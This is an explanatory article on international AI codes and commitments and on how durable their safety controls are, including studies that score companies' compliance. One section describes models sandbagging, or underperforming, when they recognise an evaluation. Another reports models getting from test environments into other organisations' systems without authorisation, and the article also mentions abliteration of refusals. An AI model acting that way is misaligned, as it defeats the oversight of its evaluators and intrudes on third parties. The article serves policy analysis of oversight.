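# Global codes for AI and the durability of safety controls

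## What a code for AI is, and what makes a control last

A code for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of principles or commitments for those who build or use AI systems. Governments, international bodies and technology companies have published many since 2016. A few are binding law, but most are soft law, meaning written rules that states or companies accept without legal penalties for breaking them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) quotes Gutierrez and Marchant, who define soft law in terms of expectations that governments cannot directly enforce.

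*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) measures how soft an agreement is by its precision (how exactly the wording fixes what to do), obligation (whether the wording legally binds the parties) and delegation (whether another body, such as a court, can interpret the rule). States that relax any of these can reach agreement sooner and with less effort, and they gain time to learn, but a party that finds the agreement inconvenient has less reason to stick to it. Voluntary codes inside companies involve the same trade-off. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) says they are quick to adopt and amend, but also notes the complaint that they are tokenistic.

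A code's force depends on who issued it as well as how it is worded. "Must" normally signals a duty and "should" a recommendation, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a "should" as enforceable if the body that issued it has enforcement powers.

The most demanding codes concern developers, the companies or bodies that train frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also includes danger in the definition. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, such as letting a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The word "could" is deliberate, because many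 duties have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A model that was at the frontier a few years ago has since left the category without losing any of its abilities, so a rule that covers only "frontier" models may no longer cover it.

A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to keep an AI system's behaviour or use within set limits. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for nerve-agent recipes, a company rule that a named executive must sign off before a model is released, and a lock on the server room. A control is durable if it still works after the systems it covers, and the people who run it, have changed. Oversight is the work of people or institutions who watch an AI system or its developer and have the power to intervene.

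An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations are central to safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, list the usual contents: a description of the capabilities that would call for extra safety measures, a promise to test for them, the measures that would follow, and a promise to pause development and deployment if the company cannot put those measures in place. The list does not include checks by anyone outside the company or penalties for breaking a promise.

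### From text to effect

A code has an effect only when somebody behaves differently because of it, and a good deal has to happen between the text and that moment. The chain has eight links:

1. a principle, which states the aim;
2. a checkable duty, an act that an outsider can confirm somebody did or did not do;
3. a trigger, which settles when the duty applies and to whom;
4. a test, which produces the evidence;
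5. a supervisor, who reads the evidence and can act on it;
6. a penalty, which makes breaking the rule cost more than keeping it;
7. a revision procedure, which lets someone change the rule when it stops fitting;
8. an institution that does all this, year after year, with a budget and a staff.

Anderljung and colleagues group much the same work into three building blocks: processes to set and update safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. The longer list is more useful for finding faults. The duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release is enough to show what each link has to supply.

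The principle behind that duty might read "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", an example from Schuett and colleagues. Few people would object to this principle, but nobody can check whether it has been met. It is meant to state an aim clearly enough that people can later tell whether a more specific rule serves it.

Turning the aim into a duty requires deciding how exact to make it. In the loosest version that Schuett and colleagues sketch, companies must use adequate methods for testing their systems. A tighter version names the kinds of capability to test for, involves independent outsiders and requires companies to consider the results when deciding whether to release a system. The tightest prescribes the whole testing regime. An inspector can check compliance with the tight version quickly, but it soon becomes outdated because the science of testing is young. The loose version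 stays current for longer but leaves the inspector to argue over what counts as "adequate". The duty must also define "release", because a company can use a model internally for months before it sells access, and thieves can steal a model before anyone deploys it. If a developer may wait until the last day before release to test, it has no duty to test during that period.

The duty to test also needs a trigger, because most models can do nothing dangerous and testing them all would be a waste. A capability threshold is a level of ability (such as real help with building a biological weapon) at which stronger controls apply. It can't trigger this duty, because only testing can show whether a model has reached it. Rule-makers therefore need a proxy that they can observe before testing. A common one is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies, counted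 in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting there, but they warn that high-quality data and new algorithms can also produce top performance. Training compute can therefore become a less accurate guide to capability.

The test has to find a dangerous ability if the model has one. This is hard because nobody can try every task that a general-purpose model might perform, and because a model's measured ability depends on how hard the testers work to draw it out, with better prompts, extra training or access to tools. Specialists call this elicitation. A careless test of a dangerous model can produce the same report as a careful test of a harmless one. Schuett and colleagues note that the developer's own employees are best placed to do elicitation well, since the methods that work differ from model to model. The people most likely to find a dangerous ability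 therefore work for the company that would lose most from the finding.

For that reason, a supervisor needs not only the report but also access to the model or to the people who worked on it, enough skill to see when a test was half-hearted, and the legal power to delay a release. It needs all of this before the launch announcement, while it can still act.

A government can punish a breach afterwards, with fines, liability for damage or an order to take the product off the market. Or it can set conditions beforehand, by requiring a licence or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). Schuett and colleagues favour neither approach and expect a mixture of the two. One reason to favour conditions for a duty to test before release is that some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and a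 fine cannot recall the downloaded copies.

Revision matters even when a model passes its test, because people find ways to do more with a model after its release. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of users who got markedly better answers from language models just by asking them to reason step by step. Customers can also train a model further on their own data or connect it to new tools. A passed test covers only the ways people knew how to use the model at the time. Someone must have the authority to order a second test, add a new danger to the list and move the trigger, and must be able to act faster than a legislature usually does.

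All of these jobs recur with each new model. The institution at the end of the chain has to keep paying people to do them through changes of government and, perhaps harder, through years in which nothing goes wrong. It also has to retain what it learns, and some lessons take more than five years to learn. Schuett and colleagues recount that American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants, then moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, after it became clear that the detailed requirements were burdensome and still could not prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island.

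The chain fails if any one link fails. An excellent test achieves nothing if the trigger exempts the one model that needed it, and a heavy fine deters nobody if the supervisor cannot tell that a breach took place. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the eight links has a 95% chance of holding in a given case, independently of the others. All eight would then hold about 66% of the time, or about 43% if each link's chance were 90%. Real links are not independent. A skilled supervisor can make up for a vague duty, but one budget cut can disable the supervisor, the test and the revision procedure together. Even so, a government should probably spend its money on the weaker links rather than keep strengthening its best one.

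### Abandoned, outdated, outmatched

A control is abandoned when people drop it, even if the technology has not changed. A developer in a hurry might skip the tests, or run them the night before launch and ignore the result. A ministry might cut the inspectors' budget. Abandonment can also look like compliance. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to a box-ticking attitude. At the extreme, a company files the form and nobody reads it.

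An outdated control no longer covers the risks that matter, even if everyone still cooperates with it. For example, a company might test for all five dangers on an official list while its new model presents a sixth. Or a more efficient training method might produce last year's dangerous abilities with a tenth of the computation, well below the threshold at which the control applies.

An outmatched control fails because the model can get past it, even though the rule is current and the staff are willing to enforce it. One way this can happen is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on an evaluation. A model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use could sandbag only when it is being evaluated. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, finds that it has become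 more common for models to make that distinction. A control can also be outmatched without any evasion, because a model's work may be too difficult for the people who have to assess it. Both problems stem from the capability gap, the difference in ability between an AI system and whoever supervises it.

The three failures can look identical from outside because each can produce a clean test report. A rough way to sort them is to ask whether the control would work if staff were willing and well funded and the rule were up to date. If so, people have abandoned the control or it has gone out of date; if not, the system has outmatched it. The repair depends on which failure has occurred. Higher fines may bring back an abandoned test, but if the model has outmatched the test, they only make people follow a procedure that finds nothing.

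Most older safety rules never face that last problem, but a control on AI can fail in all three ways. A bridge's load limit can fail in at most two, because the town can stop enforcing it or the posted figure can go out of date as the steel rusts. The strength of the bridge and the weight of a lorry don't change because someone is measuring them. People can still cheat. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the exhaust emissions during it, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a stark illustration of gaming the rules. But engineers designed that software, and investigators could look for them. An AI model may learn to recognise a test during training without anyone having intended it, and this ability may well grow along with the abilities that made the test necessary.

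Controls have to be judged over decades partly because some of the harms could be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues describe a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A control that lapses after thirty years has not protected anyone from that outcome. Early rules may also shape later ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the European Union's binding AI Act took its definition of an AI system from the soft law of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The extreme case is lock-in, in which nobody can change a rule or a value any longer, even if it proves wrong.

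## What the main codes say and whom they bind

Most codes cover only the first steps from stating a principle to putting it into effect. Of the eleven described here, written between 2017 and the end of 2026, four are statements of principle, five are voluntary commitments by developers, and two are tied to law. Only the European Union's Code of Practice is backed by a regulator that can fine a developer.

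### Statements of principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought AI researchers to the Asilomar conference centre in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. Under these principles, developers should cooperate rather than cut corners on safety, people should choose whether to hand decisions to AI, and systems that can improve themselves should face strict controls. Investment in AI should also come with funding for research on its beneficial use, but the principles set no proportion, so a company could claim to comply while funding very little. Thousands of people signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk, but they signed as individuals and their companies took on no duty. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, in a resolution that LegiScan reproduces.

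Governments wrote their own list of principles in 2019, through the OECD. *Appendix*, from Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission, gives the list's five headings: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It puts the number of adherent countries at more than 47. The United States is an adherent. China isn't, but as a member of the G20, the group of large economies, it endorsed principles drawn from the OECD list a month after that list came out. The list is a recommendation, with no penalty for ignoring it. When the adherents revised it in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

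UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the code with the widest reach. All 193 of its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The recommendation is in places more concrete than the OECD's list. For example, states agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and they are supposed to report to UNESCO periodically on what they have done. The recommendation binds a developer only if the developer's government turns it into law. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

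The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are hardly more exact than the Asilomar ones. King Charles had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran confidential discussions that produced the ten principles. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop them, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). One principle is that prudence at the frontier is common sense. Another is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as quoted in an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Humans must always stay in control, because the "stakes are ultimate".

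IT-Online (2026) describes the drafters' aim as framing the human values and limits against which people can judge their choices, rather than prescribing a regulatory system. It also quotes John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who says engineers still need to settle who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor the system as it changes, and be equipped to step in when something goes wrong. Until somebody does that work, it is hard to see how anyone could catch a developer breaking a principle of prudence.

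### Developers' promises, 2023 to 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard unreleased models against theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance in the meantime.

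In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies then chaired by Japan, published the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, including testing models before and after release and labelling AI-made content. Companies do not sign the code. Since 2025 they have been able to report voluntarily on their own practices by answering a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

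Unlike the earlier texts, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 included a condition for stopping. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more later. The signatories include Zhipu AI of China as well as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework defining the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one company's promise could require it to stop while another's allowed it to continue with an equally dangerous model.

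### The White House accord and its four layers

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Under the accord, each company is to apply four layers of controls and audits to its frontier models.

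The lowest layer consists of "robust internal controls" that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends. These controls apply during both training and deployment, and the named examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine connects that wording to a series of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from test environments into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed test incidents. The layer does not define how much capability is too much, so a company could accurately record that a model had become able to help with a chemical attack and still carry on.

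An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults. The signatories promise to "empower" this team but don't list its powers, so it is unclear whether it could delay a release. They also state no protection for its members from the managers whose product they would delay.

The outside check could add the most. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that developers currently do much of their own safety evaluation. Under the accord, each must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". But the company decides what is intended. If it designs a filter to stop nine in ten dangerous requests, and the filter does so, the auditor would have to pass it. Business Standard adds that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.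 The requirement for an outside check also leaves open how often the auditor comes, how much access it gets and whether the public will see its findings.

Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find, though there is no deadline for doing so. The committee's independence may also mean little if one shareholder can replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta because he holds a majority of the votes.

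None of the four layers includes reporting to a public official. As Infosecurity Magazine notes, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) similarly describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the layers into law over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which could fill many of the gaps, though the companies would be setting those standards for themselves.

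### The Paris Call and its three commitments

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting at which both governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the White House accord. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), although the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

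Official copies of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security differ on which states signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All three took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the Dutch list may include states that attended but did not sign. Japan is probably one of them. Its chief cabinet secretary said Tokyo had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي*, from the Egyptian outlet elbalad.news.

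The wording also varies. The Dutch copy and the one from Macron's office, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy omits it. None of the three commitments depends on the word. Still, a signatory that later denied having agreed to verification could cite the Canadian copy as an official text.

**A common framework for evaluation and risk management.** Governments, researchers and developers are to build shared standards and tests that keep pace with frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository. The text does not specify who will write the framework, by when, or who decides whether a finding is too sensitive to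 publish. Stanciuc notes that there are no shared risk limits, which is probably the largest gap. Without them, two laboratories could report identical results and draw opposite conclusions about whether to release the model.

**Responsibility according to each actor's role.** Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. What this requires varies by country, and it requires nothing where no authority has set or recognised a standard. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives outsiders little access could argue that continuing to do so is consistent with existing practice.

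The Call's most concrete promise, in the same commitment, is that developers must have fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. This covers the months before release, which a duty to test at launch would miss. But the text does not settle what would oblige a company to use the mechanisms. The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes open-weight copies on other people's computers. For those copies, developers only acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Governments recognise a need for laws that establish who is accountable for large-scale damage, but do not promise to pass any.

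**Information sharing, reporting and early warning.** The signatories want rapid alerts about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and warning signs of either. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text does not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name who should receive the report. Governments make a firmer promise to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation, and a journalist could later check whether those channels exist.

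Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The complaint is right about penalties, since the text contains none. It is less fair to the shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels, since an outsider could at least confirm that these exist.

### Texts tied to law

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds any company that offers such models in the EU, whether or not it signs. Signatories have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show it by some other means.

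The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its duties are far more exact than those in the Paris Call. For example, a developer must send the authorities a first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the underlying Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, in August 2025.

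The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only treaty among the eleven texts. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Ukraine, but not China. Signing shows that a state intends to join, but the treaty binds a state only after that state has ratified it and it has entered into force. It enters into force three months or a little more after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council. A year after opening for signature, the convention was still not in force.

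States that join the treaty must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to challenge decisions that affect them. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state may choose its own measures for other companies. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also has no rules specifically for frontier models, so even if every state ratified it, it would not require developers to run a particular test before release.

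### The codes side by side

| Code | Addressee | Most specific duty | Trigger | Method of checking | Consequence of breach | Notable non-signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (2017) | Researchers and developers | Fund research on beneficial use | None | None | None | Companies as such |
| OECD principles (2019) | Governments and those who build or use AI | Be able to override or retire harmful systems (added 2024) | Risk of undue harm | OECD reviews of national policy | None | China |
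| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Member states | No social scoring or mass surveillance | None | States' own reports | None | United States |
| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Developers and society at large | Keep humans in control | None | None | None | No Chinese company among the named contributors |
| White House commitments (2023) | Seven companies, later sixteen | Internal and external red-teaming | Model beyond the mid-2023 frontier | Companies' own reports | None in the text | xAI; Chinese developers |
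| Hiroshima code (2023) | Developers of advanced AI | Test before and after release | "Advanced" system, no number | Voluntary OECD questionnaire | None | No signature procedure |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Do not develop or deploy above the risk threshold | Thresholds that each company sets | Published safety frameworks | None in the text | DeepSeek |
| White House accord (2026) | Six American companies | Outside assessment of controls | "Frontier model", no number | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None ("morally binding") | Microsoft, Amazon; all foreign developers |
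| Paris Call (2026) | Governments and ten companies | Be able to shut models down, even in training | "Frontier model", no number | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | None in the text | United States, China, Google, Meta |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Report the gravest incidents within two days | 10^25 FLOP (safety chapter) | Reports to the Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Meta; xAI (two of three chapters) |
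| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States | Assess and reduce risks to rights and democracy | Ratification and entry into force | States' reports to a conference of the parties | No fines | China |

### What changed between 2017 and 2026

Duties have become more specific, though less steadily than the codes' dates suggest. The Asilomar signatories agreed that developers should not cut corners, while signatories of the EU code have a deadline set in days. The newest voluntary texts also include audit teams, board committees and shutdown mechanisms within companies, which no 2017 code contained. Yet neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call repeats the Seoul promise to halt a model whose risks the company cannot contain. Developers have promised more ways to notice a danger and better ways to stop, but have said less about when they would have to stop.

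More developers have also signed at least one set of commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the EU code, the accord and the Paris Call. Google signed all of these except the Paris Call, Microsoft all except the accord, and Meta all except the Paris Call and the EU code. The Paris Call's promise of a shutdown mechanism therefore covers some of the largest developers but not their closest competitors.

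Of the eleven texts, only the EU code connects a developer's conduct to a fine, and that fine comes from the EU AI Act, not the code itself. The others rely on developers' concern for their reputation, or on the possibility that a government will later write the commitments into law.

The United States and China have seldom accepted the same text, and those they both accepted required little of either country. Both endorsed the G20 principles in 2019 and the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI risk, in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention but China has not, and neither has signed the Paris Call. The closest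 the two countries have come to sharing a checkable duty is through their companies. In Seoul, China's Zhipu AI and its American rivals all promised to publish a safety framework. Britain hopes to bring both governments into a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

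## How a principle becomes a checkable duty, and how often it is met

One of the 2023 White House commitments was to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are a model's trained parameters, so a thief who copies them has the model. The promise was sensible but too vague for an engineer to know what to do differently.

Turning such a promise into a practice that somebody can check takes five steps. First, someone has to interpret the promise, for instance by settling whether it covers half-trained models and whether the likely thief is a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Second, someone has to specify acts, such as keeping the weights on a short list of machines and requiring two people to approve any copy. Third, each act needs an owner with the time and authority to do it. Fourth, the owner has to record evidence, perhaps a log of everyone who opened the files.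 Fifth, a person who did not do the work has to compare the evidence with the specification.

A poor choice early on limits what the later steps can achieve. If a company decides that it only needs to keep out criminals, it can carry out every later step perfectly and still lose its weights to a spy agency. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, also points out that consensus on a principle does not justify the particular rules people derive from it. Everyone may want secure weights, but detecting disloyal employees involves monitoring staff, and the companies that made the White House promise also promised to advance privacy.

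### Agreement on principles

Most early codes stated principles without turning them into checkable duties. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them issued after 2016, and counted how many mentioned each principle. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

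These counts show that the documents used similar words, but not that they agreed on what to do. Documents that called for transparency, for example, differed on what companies should disclose, including source code, the use of data, a system's limitations and investments in AI. A company that published its source code could therefore meet one document's standard for transparency and fail another's. The documents also differed on method. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

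The convergence was also geographically limited. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents, and Jobin and colleagues found none from an individual African or South American country.

### Four differences from medicine

The principles in these documents closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. That resemblance had given the AI principles some credibility. Mittelstadt argued that medicine's principles work because of four supporting conditions that AI development lacked. Seven years later, some parts of his argument hold up better than others.

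**Common aims and fiduciary duties.** A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. Doctors owe one to their patients, and strict regulation limits how far hospitals can put money ahead of patients' health. A technology company's managers owe their main duty to shareholders, and users have no equivalent claim on them. This is still largely true, even at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but the law lets shareholders, not users, sue over how they do so.

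**Professional history and norms.** Medical ethics draws on centuries of cases, and some of its most important rules followed scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers had been through nothing similar in 2019, but they have since had at least some formative failures, such as the test incidents behind the White House accord's clause on unintended hacking. Mittelstadt also observed that a doctor often sees the effect of a decision quickly, while the people who design an AI system may never learn whom it harmed. This still makes it much harder for AI developers to build up the same kind of experience.

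**Proven methods.** Hospitals use ethics committees, licensing boards and peer review to turn "avoid harm" into rules for a ward, and have revised these methods over decades. Mittelstadt found that methods for building values into software existed, but that researchers had mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. Developers now have recognisable methods of their own, including red-teaming, tests for dangerous capabilities and published safety frameworks. He is still right that the methods are unproven, since it is hard to show that a developer with a better framework causes less harm.

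**Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep writing software. The law has changed more on accountability than on any of the other points. The European Union can fine developers under the AI Act, and California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer violates its own safety framework. However, these penalties fall on companies. Mittelstadt also proposed licensing the people who develop high-risk systems, but engineers at frontier developers still need no licence.

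### The White House commitments, scored

The White House commitments are the best-measured case of whether companies do what they have promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text the companies had accepted. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, giving 480 scores. Two researchers scored each item independently, supplying a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the others. A company received a point only if material it had itself published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator, so leaks and press reports did not count.

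OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53% in the preprint revised in September 2025, which is the version used here. The abstract of the conference version gives 52% on its web page and 54% in the paper, but the results sections of the preprint and the conference paper both give 53.3%.

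The spread between indicators is more informative than the average.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
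| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since such reports also advertise the models. All 16 also got the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Membership required little, and the researchers could not tell whether members shared any information about risks with one another. The companies did much worse on actions that would have been expensive or awkward, such as giving a safety team the power to delay a product.

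Some of the scoring was generous. The highest-scoring commitment, on watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made images and sound, averaged 92%, but half the companies made no image or audio models and so passed without doing anything. The other half still averaged 84%. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse material. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment did not specify how much protection was enough.

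The 53% also doesn't measure the effect of the commitments, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. They may have earned some of the points for things they were already doing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Those six include the largest AI developers, which have more staff to run safety programmes and write about them. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to what the White House wanted.

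### The weight-security promise in detail

The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues used three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. Eleven companies met none of these, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two each. Only Anthropic said it had an insider-threat programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

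The average for this commitment is 17% in the abstracts but 22.9% in the body of the paper. Only the lower figure can be right. Sixteen companies and three indicators make 48 possible points. If eleven companies scored zero and none scored three, the other five could have earned at most ten points, or 21%.

The promise was more specific than "frontier AI should be secure" because it named some actions. But nobody specified how strong the cybersecurity had to be or what would count as an insider-threat programme. Each company could choose who was responsible and what records to keep. Nobody had the job of checking, so Wang and colleagues had to check from outside, using what the companies had chosen to put on their websites.

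A zero may therefore reflect silence rather than a breach. A company may have excellent security and prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Keeping quiet would not break its word, since only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Some of the eleven barely develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. The researchers scored Meta on a flagship model whose weights anyone can download, so Meta had something to protect only before release. The researchers may also have missed a relevant page, because companies often take documents down or place them several layers deep in their websites. Some of the eleven may also have done nothing. Nobody can tell from the public record alone which explanation fits which company.

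The reverse error is also possible. A point for limiting access to weights shows only that a company published a statement saying it does so, and the controls might not work.

The need for secrecy is a reasonable defence of some of the zeros, but it doesn't justify saying nothing. A company can disclose that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how to get round it. At least one company gave public evidence on each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves. If that is too risky, a company could show its access logs privately to an inspector, who would publish only whether the company passed. The White House commitments provided for neither the inspection nor the publication of its result.

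Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would be enough to show they have been met, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require a public report, perhaps six months after signing. The report would take little effort and would help show what companies changed because they signed, which is the main thing that cannot be learned from Wang and colleagues' own scores.

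### Safety frameworks, scored against other industries

Safety frameworks should do better, since their purpose is to turn a general promise into specific rules. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how developers manage risk, examined the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit of 2024. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave lower marks for wording such as "may consider" than for "will".

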